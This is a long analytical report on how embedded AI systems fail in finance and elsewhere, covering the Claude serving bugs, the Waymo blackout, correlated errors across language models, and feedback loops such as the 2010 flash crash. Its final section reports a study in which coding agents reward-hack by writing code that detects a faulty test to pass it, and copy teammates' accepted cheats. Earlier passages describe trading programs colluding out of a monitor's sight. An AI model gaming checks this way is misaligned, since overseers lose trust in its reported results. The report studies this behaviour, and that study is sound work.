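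The other two bugs began around 25 August and interfered with how the models choose each next word. Language models generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word and picking from the most likely. One bug occasionally gave a high probability to a choice that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other sometimes removed the most likely choice. It had existed for some time, but a fix for a different problem hid it until engineers removed that fix.

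Anthropic's ordinary quality tests were not sensitive enough to show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs. The log shows that Anthropic opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. Engineers corrected the faulty routing on 4 September and finished the remaining repairs two weeks later.

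An obvious failure of the same company's models ended much sooner than the first August bug, which lasted 30 days. On 14 December 2025, a network error prevented requests to several Claude models from completing. The disruption lasted 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

The longer failure was milder at any given moment, but it lasted 24 days before the routing problem grew. If traffic was steady, the 0.8 percent of requests misrouted in that time equals the number that a complete outage of about 4.6 hours would have affected, which is slightly longer than our bank's tolerance for payments. The comparison is rough, because many misrouted requests probably still got good answers, and one odd answer is better for a customer than no service. However, if the tolerance covered only downtime, none of those 24 days would count towards it.

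A customer that tested the model daily might have noticed the bug before Anthropic did, but probably not while it affected few requests. Suppose the bank used Sonnet 4 to summarize fraud alerts and tested it each day on 100 old alerts whose correct summaries it knew, and that the model normally got five wrong. Even if every affected request had produced a wrong summary, the bug would at first have added less than one error a day, too few for the bank to distinguish from chance. At the peak, when 16 percent of requests were affected, it could have added about 15, and someone would probably have investigated.

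Averages also hid how unevenly the bug affected users. A conversation that reached the wrong server once was likely to return to it, and about 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A bank that knew only the name of its model could not have worked out its exposure, which also depended on whose servers ran the model.

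Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve real users. Outsiders disagreed about what the case showed. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, stressed how hard it is to get identical results from three kinds of chips. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. If he was right, this ordinary software practice might have caught at least one bug before it affected anyone's answers.

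In 2026, Claude Code users complained about quality for six weeks before Anthropic traced the problem to three changes it had made in March and April, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes affected the product built around the model, but not the model itself or the interface other companies use to call it. A bank testing the model directly would have found no decline, even while its own programmers were getting worse help from Claude Code. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

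### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

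Waymo (2026) later reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of the stops were at dark signals. More than 96 percent of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

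This is the closest of these incidents to adaptive failure. Each car responded to uncertainty with more caution, which is sensible for one car at one broken light. The blackout created that uncertainty for hundreds of cars in the same few hours, and they all requested help from the same group of people. Waymo said the arrangement had worked in smaller outages, so it would probably have passed a test based on one of those.

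A bank's human fallback can fail in the same way. Suppose 20 analysts can each review 20 held payments an hour, or 400 in total. An unfamiliar pattern of fraud lowers the screening model's confidence, and it starts holding 600 an hour. The queue grows by 200 an hour, so after four hours 800 payments are waiting. Even if the model then stopped holding payments, the analysts would need another two hours to clear them. The model would be running normally and following its instructions throughout.

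The city reported more harm than Waymo did. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, and it declined to speculate about what those workers had experienced. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo might reasonably have tolerated an hour or two of disruption for its own passengers, but a few minutes would be too long for a car to block an ambulance.

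Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. This should reduce the remote workers' load, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. A new test should therefore check whether cars still cross dark junctions safely, as well as how quickly the queue clears.

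### When a provider withdraws the service

Waymo deliberately suspended its service while the city was already short of transport, though in most areas the suspension lasted less than a day. In the other incidents, the supplier wanted to restore the product, and its customers only had to cope until it did. If a provider leaves a market for legal or political reasons, or a government forbids customers to use it, the service may never return.

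The length of notice then matters more than the speed of repair. Suppose our bank needs ten weeks to choose another screening model, check it against past payments and connect it to its systems. It would have to rely on its fallback for about 40 days if it got 30 days' notice, and for the full ten weeks if it got none. Most surveyed firms rely on contracts, which could require notice or help with the move but could not make a provider continue a service that the law prohibited.

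The bank also needs to know which of its other suppliers use the same provider. If its case-management software calls that provider's model, the analysts could lose their alert summaries on the day they have to take over all the screening. The bank can test for this without predicting what any government will do, by blocking every connection to the provider at once, including those inside purchased products, and seeing what else stops working.

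### Gaps in surveys and incident records

The survey answers are firms' own judgments, and firms may differ in what they count as "deep knowledge" of a vendor's model. Because the answers go to the authorities that supervise them, firms may also overstate their monitoring and understate how freely their agents act, in order to appear careful. Firms cannot report a model that a supplier has embedded in a product without telling them, so the figures for dependence on third parties are probably too low.

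Incident accounts have a similar weakness, because the company whose service failed usually holds the data. At a regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo mentioned a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential but disclosed it three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Outside accounts can also be wrong. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

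Quiet failures are less likely to become public. Anyone could see a stationary taxi or an error page, and thousands of programmers were comparing their experiences with Claude. Starling's faulty sanctions screening was hidden from outsiders, and the bank itself missed it for more than five years. A list of public incidents therefore overrepresents outages relative to wrong answers, and an operator that chose its scenarios in proportion to the list would neglect quiet failures.

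The accounts of these incidents also have no common measure of reach. Each uses whatever unit the company had available, and none of these units can be converted into harm to users.

| Incident | How the accounts measure reach | What an operator would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows devices | How long each hospital, airline or bank could not provide its service |
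| Claude, August 2025 | Share of requests to a model | How many answers were wrong, and what people used them for |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Error responses over time | Which customers' services stopped, and for how long |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Stops of two minutes or more | How long each car blocked the road, and who was behind it |

The failure rate of embedded AI is the number of failures divided by the number of systems in use and the time they had been running. The Bank and FCA survey counts systems but not their failures, and incident reports leave out the systems that kept working. The number of failures would also depend on whether it included those during tests, such as the cases Anthropic disclosed in which it told Claude that the model was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet.

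An operator can take only limited reassurance from its own good record. If a bank has run its screening model for 24 months without a serious failure, and the risk is the same each month, that risk could still be as high as about 12 percent a month, at 95 percent confidence. This limit also assumes that the bank would have noticed any failure.

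## Why separate AI systems fail on the same cases

A bank that cannot establish how often its screening model fails might add a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. If each model gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will get the same payment wrong only once in a million. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programs written separately by different people failed independently, and researchers have since studied the mistakes of language models. Both groups found that mistakes coincide much more often than chance would explain.

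### Difficulty and coincident failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how two programs can fail together even if their authors never communicated. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. The difficulty of a case is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If a case has a difficulty of 1 percent, two programs drawn at random from the population will both fail on it with a probability of 1 percent of 1 percent, so on any one case they are independent. But difficulty varies, and nobody knows which case will arrive next. The probability that both programs fail on a random case is the average of the squared difficulty, which equals

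p² + the variance of difficulty,

where p is the average failure rate of a single program. A variance is never negative, so on average such a pair cannot beat the independent estimate of p². It matches that estimate only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose 10 percent of the bank's payments are hard, perhaps because the payee's name has several English spellings. Each model fails on 1 percent of the hard payments and on none of the others, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Both models fail on the same payment in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the estimate that assumes independent failures, and the extra 9 in a million is the variance in the failure rate across payments. When the first model fails, the payment must be a hard one, so the second model's chance of failing rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

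The second model adds less as failures become concentrated in fewer cases, even if each model's overall failure rate stays the same.

| Share of payments that are hard | Each model's failure rate on them | Each model's overall failure rate | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
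| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to systems that teams deliberately build by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one screening model does poorly on names with many spellings, and the other only on very short names, the two could fail together less often than two independent models would. Engineers already use this idea. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of an aircraft with several instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles.

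The bank can't use either formula to calculate how often its own two models will fail together, because it would have to try many separately built models on a single payment to work out how difficult that payment is. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that people must measure the reliability of their particular system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in ordinary testing, which improves systems but can also make them more alike. If the bank tunes both models on the same archive of old alerts, both will improve, but their remaining failures may be mostly of kinds missing from the archive.

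### The beta factor

Safety engineers in nuclear power and other industries have long used a simpler formula. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables both components, and the remaining failures are independent. If each component fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Joint failure is therefore about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. If p is the share of the year for which each of two models is unavailable, each is down for nearly nine hours. Independent outages would overlap for about 32 seconds a year on average, but with a β of 0.1 the overlap is about 53 minutes. That overlap would probably be concentrated in rare, long outages. A common cause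 could produce no overlap for several years and then a single outage that lasts longer than the bank's four-hour tolerance.

The first term also limits how much better components help. If the bank makes both models ten times as reliable and β stays the same, joint failure becomes about ten times rarer, not 100 times.

US nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives the share of failure events that disable exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts estimate these shares from a national database of failures at nuclear plants. For one type of pump failure, it estimates that about 1.1 percent of events disable two pumps, rising to about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or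 extreme temperature. The shares are becoming harder to estimate because common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

An AI operator has only patchy incident records, so it has much less data to work from. An operator that assumes a β of 0.1 for two language models is guessing until it has measured how often they fail together.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

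The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study of N-version programming, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In N-version programming, people write several versions of a program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

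Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Students who lived 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is also the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

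Advocates of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected that the students had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process at UCLA had produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed using a process close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent.

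The reply successfully defends the finding, which Knight and Leveson had limited to the problem they studied. It cannot rule out that a stricter process would reduce coincident failures, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would probably not help much.

The experiment also supports redundancy. A majority vote among three of the versions failed on average about 0.004 percent of the time, roughly one-seventeenth as often as a single version. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. An operator has one particular combination, so the average over all of them gives little assurance about its own.

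### Errors that language models share

N-version programming was expensive because people had to write every version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write code cheaply. It is just as easy to send a question to three different models and take a vote.

If two models both get a case wrong but give different answers, the operator can see the disagreement and send the case to a person. If they give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to alert the operator. Two models that are both wrong always give the same answer when the only choices are to release a payment or hold it.

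*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the published answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. Pairs agreed 42 percent of the time on the first and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Two people would probably also agree more often than chance, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. But shared errors make a second model less useful to an operator as a check on the first, even if people would share them too.

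When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

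Models from competing companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the problem. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 80 points in the same direction, even if neither made a mistake. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training.

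### Whether better models and different suppliers help

Shared errors may not disappear as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. On the second leaderboard, their regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 14 percentage points more often than two average models do.

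Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by another method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculate how often two models agree, subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest value that difference could have. For example, two models that each get 90 percent of ten-option questions right would give the same answer about 81 percent of the time by chance. If they agree 88 percent of the time, their similarity is 7 divided by 19, or about 0.37. Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

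Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain most of the trend.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well over a year old. Any mistake in the answer key would also distort their results, because the studies would count two models that both chose the correct answer as sharing an error. Still, the two studies agree, and the newer results on law and forecasting give no sign that the problem has gone away.

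More accurate models can share a larger proportion of their errors and still fail together less often. Suppose two older models each get 20 percent of cases wrong, and the second is wrong on 40 percent of the first one's errors. They fail together on 8 percent of all cases. Two newer models that each get 5 percent wrong, with the second wrong on 60 percent of the first one's errors, fail together on 3 percent. A bank choosing between them should prefer the newer pair. But in that pair, the second model catches only 40 percent of the first one's errors, compared with 60 percent in the older pair.

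Using AI systems from different suppliers reduces shared failures, but not by much. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the second. Choosing another company would avoid only that extra agreement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are weak evidence that systems are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same underlying models, and use the same tests.

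The same paper summarizes two experiments on AI-written software. In one, Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The result depended much more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompt. A second model is therefore often worth having, but the operator must find out which one to pair with the first.

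Choosing models that produce their answers in different ways may reduce shared errors only slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored groups of models on this diversity. Models in the 200 most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models in equally capable groups. The difference was 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The uncertainty range ran from a reduction of 0.09 to an increase of 0.01, so there may be no benefit.

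### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors also matter when each bank uses only one model, because if one bank wrongly blocks a customer, the next may make the same error. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations make decisions with the same model, or with models that behave alike.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. The gap shows that 20 firms with different models can offer applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances. It doesn't measure error, because some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom any good method would reject.

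### Shared infrastructure

The studies of shared errors compared answers, so they provide no evidence about whether two models would stop at the same time. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. Redundant programs that do the same job may fail together, or one digital component may fail and disable many pieces of equipment that depend on it. For the second kind, they advise analysts to model the dependencies explicitly.

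A bank that runs the same AI model on two clouds is better protected against a cloud outage, but both copies will make the same mistakes. If it instead runs two suppliers' models on one cloud, some of their mistakes will differ, but an outage can stop both at once. Since a few companies provide most of the cloud computing that UK financial firms use, two AI suppliers may well depend on the same provider. A failure in the bank's own login system or network can also stop both models.

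Even very different models make the same errors when they rely on the same faulty input. Cloudflare's older traffic software was a poor fallback because it read the same bad file as the newer version. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that however many models an organization combines, they all judge the work against the same specification. If Starling had used ten excellent models to screen against its list of 39 names, none of them would have looked for the 3,049 names missing from it.

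### What to demand of a second model

The evidence the bank needs depends on why it would switch. If the first model has stopped, the second must be accurate enough by itself, handle the full volume of payments, and not depend on whatever failed. It hardly matters in this case whether the two models make the same mistakes. The bank can test the second model by cutting off the first model's supplier, cloud and data feeds together at a busy time. It should also ask the second supplier how much capacity it has reserved, because other banks may switch to the same model in the same hour.

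If the first model is giving wrong answers, the bank needs to know how many of those answers the second would also get wrong. The second model's overall accuracy can be a very misleading guide to this. Suppose each model is wrong on 1 percent of payments. The bank runs the second model on 300 payments that the first got wrong, and it gets 120 of them wrong. Both models are then wrong on 0.4 percent of all payments, rather than the 0.01 percent expected if their errors were independent. The second model is still useful as a check, since it catches 60 percent of the first one's errors, but it is not a reliable fallback for the kinds of payments that both get wrong.

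If all 300 errors came from payments on which the two models disagreed, they would exclude every payment that both got wrong, and the second model would appear to catch everything. The bank also needs errors from other sources, such as random samples that analysts review without seeing either model's score, past payments whose outcome it knows, and test names that staff have planted in a copy of the system.

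A third language model is a poor substitute for the analysts. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent. But on questions with a known answer, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the Qwen model 41 percent.

To find what share of the first model's failures the second model can also get wrong, the bank can divide the joint failure rate it would accept by the first model's failure rate. If it would accept 1 joint failure in 100,000 payments, and the first model fails on 1 in 1,000, the second can fail on at most 1 percent of the payments the first gets wrong. To show this with 99 percent confidence, the bank would need to test the second model on about 460 of those payments, and the model would have to get every one right.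 Finding that many would mean reviewing about 460,000 ordinary payments, so in practice the bank would rely heavily on past errors and planted cases. The result would then be reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble future errors.

Claims of lower failure rates quickly become impossible to check. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million tests, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require. If a vendor claims that two models together fail once in a million cases, the operator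 should ask whether anyone observed that rate or whether the vendor only multiplied the models' individual failure rates.

The bank must also plan for disagreements between the models. If each is wrong on 1 percent of payments, they could disagree on nearly 2 percent. At 30,000 payments an hour, that is up to 600 payments to review each hour, but the 20 analysts in our earlier example can handle only 400. The second model would then reduce errors, but the growing review backlog would push the service towards its four-hour limit.

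A different kind of fallback may fail on different cases. An old rules engine that compares spellings will miss some names that a language model would catch, but it will not repeat mistakes that came from the model's training. The bank should test it on the same collection of errors, since it may still fail on the same names. Whichever fallback it chooses, the result applies only to that pair of systems, and the bank must repeat the test whenever a supplier updates either one.

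## AI components that react to stress and to one another

Two screening models can miss the same payment without exchanging any information. When components act on one another's outputs, one component's reaction can also feed back and worsen the original problem. A fixed scenario omits this feedback because the component's actions during the test can't change the scenario.

Suppose our bank prepares for payday by replaying last month's payments through its screening model. The model holds 300 an hour, the analysts can review 400, and the bank passes its test. By the next payday, many customers have AI agents that pay their bills and resend any payment that has not arrived within ten minutes. If half of all held payments lead to another that the model also holds, the 300 holds cause 150 more, those cause 75, and so on, until the total approaches 600 an hour. The analysts then fall behind by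 200 an hour. The test missed this because the customers who made the recorded payments had waited instead of resending them.

The gain of a loop is the average number of further problems that each problem causes. If the gain, g, is below 1, 300 original holds lead to a total of 300 ÷ (1 − g). At a gain of 0.25, the total is 400, and the analysts can just keep up. At a gain of 1 or more, the number keeps growing until something breaks the loop.

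Some components also change with experience. An agent scored on how few payments are waiting may learn to release doubtful ones to shorten the queue. And agents act quickly. One that takes 10,000 actions an hour will take 2,500 in the 15 minutes a duty manager needs to read an alert, call a colleague and decide what to do. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee fears that agents could speed up movements of deposits, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended.

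### The flash crash of 2010

Simple trading programs produced a loop like this long before anyone traded with language models. On 6 May 2010, US share prices had been falling on worries about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), values the contracts at over $4 billion (Chilton, 2010).

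The program's main instruction was to sell, every minute, an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes this instruction, drawing on the joint report of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule looks cautious because a seller who never exceeds 9 percent of trading volume should not overwhelm the market.

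High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold more in the next minute. In the official account reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the E-Mini fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, and the high-speed firms then passed some 27,000 contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

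The Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 3.9 percent at 2:42. It lost another 573 points, or 5.5 percent, in the next five minutes, according to Senate committee testimony by Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair.

The gain of this loop depends on how often each contract changed hands. If a contract sold by the program changed hands five times within a minute, it added five to the volume, so the program sold 0.45 more contracts in the next minute and the loop would die out. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the gain would be 1.08, and the program's sales would grow by 8 percent a minute with no new seller entering the market. Trading in the real market was less regular, but the official figures show that resales were a large part of the volume. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. If it kept to 9 percent of the volume, the whole market traded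 roughly 390,000 contracts, nearly five times the net sales of about 80,000 by investors other than middlemen.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover. The selling program continued until 2:51, so it must have sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than before, while the price was rising. Its sales alone therefore cannot explain the fall. Chilton also concluded that there was "no one culprit", because volume was already high and buyers were scarce.

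If the fund manager had tested the program on recorded prices, it would probably have passed, because recorded prices do not fall when a program sells. A useful test would have had to include other programs that could react.

Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and universities, have asked whether AI adds anything new to this old problem. One answer, recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, is that AI systems are less deterministic, meaning that the same inputs can produce different behavior. If a loop runs away in 5 percent of trials, a tester who runs ten trials has a 60 percent chance of missing it, and needs about 60 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

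Components can also overload a service without reacting to one another, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. The home batteries in our power grid example could overload the grid either way. If 20,000 batteries of 5 kilowatts each switch from charging to selling at the same price, power on the grid swings by 200 megawatts, and the resulting fall in price can make them all switch back. If each battery's agent instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes and then checks the price again, the swing is at most about 20 megawatts a minute, and many of the later agents will no longer need to switch. Customers' payment agents could also wait for random intervals before resending, but our bank cannot make them.

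### Trading programs in simulated markets

Researchers can use a simulation to observe how several programs react to one another in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market in which a few programs have access to an asset's value and the other traders do not. If the programs buy heavily whenever the asset is cheap, they push the price up and reduce their own profits. They would earn more in total if they all traded smaller amounts, but each could gain by trading more than the rest.

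The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running score for each possible trade in each situation and increasingly picks the trade with the best score. They stored only the previous round's price and asset value, and they could not communicate. They still ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than they would have in competition. Other traders found it harder to buy and sell, and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately.

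The programs came to collude in two ways. Where there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's true value, they learned a kind of threat. If the price strayed far from its usual level, they all traded aggressively for a while, so none could profit for long by abandoning the collusion. Such a threat cannot work in noisier markets, because the price may have moved by chance rather than because of a rival. In those markets, the programs colluded because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

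Suppose an aggressive trade gains 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average gain of 10, while a gentle trade always gains 5. A program that loses on its first few aggressive trades stops making them, so it never gets the results that would show they gain more on average. One that wins at first keeps making them until an unlucky run makes it stop too. Over many rounds, all the programs drift towards gentle trades.

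More random trading weakens collusion that rests on a threat but strengthens collusion that rests on faulty learning. A tester who adds random trading to make a scenario more severe could therefore make the threat-based collusion disappear.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs did not have. The objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but other traders lose the same money either way. For an operator, the lack of an agreement makes the behavior harder to detect, because there are no messages for a monitor to find. Dou and colleagues present their result as a qualitative proof of concept. They also gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps collusion but is not necessary for it.

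Language models have behaved quite differently from people in simulated markets. In a classic experiment, people trade an asset whose true value they know, yet they often bid up its price into a bubble that later bursts. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran this experiment with language models instead of people, sometimes using copies of one model and sometimes mixing several. The models mostly kept the price near the true value and produced only muted bubbles. The full paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), warns against using such markets to stand in for human ones.

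Dou's programs distorted prices and the language models kept them sensible, but the experiments gave them different opportunities to go wrong. Dou's programs started with no knowledge of finance and learned from profit over many rounds, so they could learn that gentle trading was profitable. The language models already had textbook knowledge, including the standard advice to trade at the true value. Every trader was also told that value, which removed a common reason for herding, since people often copy others who may know more. In a real crisis nobody knows what an asset is worth. Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's do, so if the shared strategy is wrong, few traders will be on the other side.

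To show how trading agents would behave in a real crisis, a test would need uncertain values, pressure to sell and agents like the ones firms use. Project Logos may come closer to this. It is a joint project of the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and two centers of the Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The launch announcement, BIS's *Project Logos* (4 June 2026), describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. A BIS project poster, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that they will look for amplification under stress and try out interventions. Neither document gives results, and Business Quarter still described the work as under way in late November.

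Firms still make little use of such agents in real markets, and in November human traders called agentic trading "a long way off", though they have an interest in that forecast (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). In the same month Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

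### How cheating spread among coding agents

Writing code is already a common job for agents in UK finance, and those agents increasingly build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether one agent's reward hacking spreads to others. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

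Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned tricks to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In most team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code. An automated check marked all code that passed the visible tests as accepted, including cheats. The rates below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

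| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network, no cheating neighbor | 2% |
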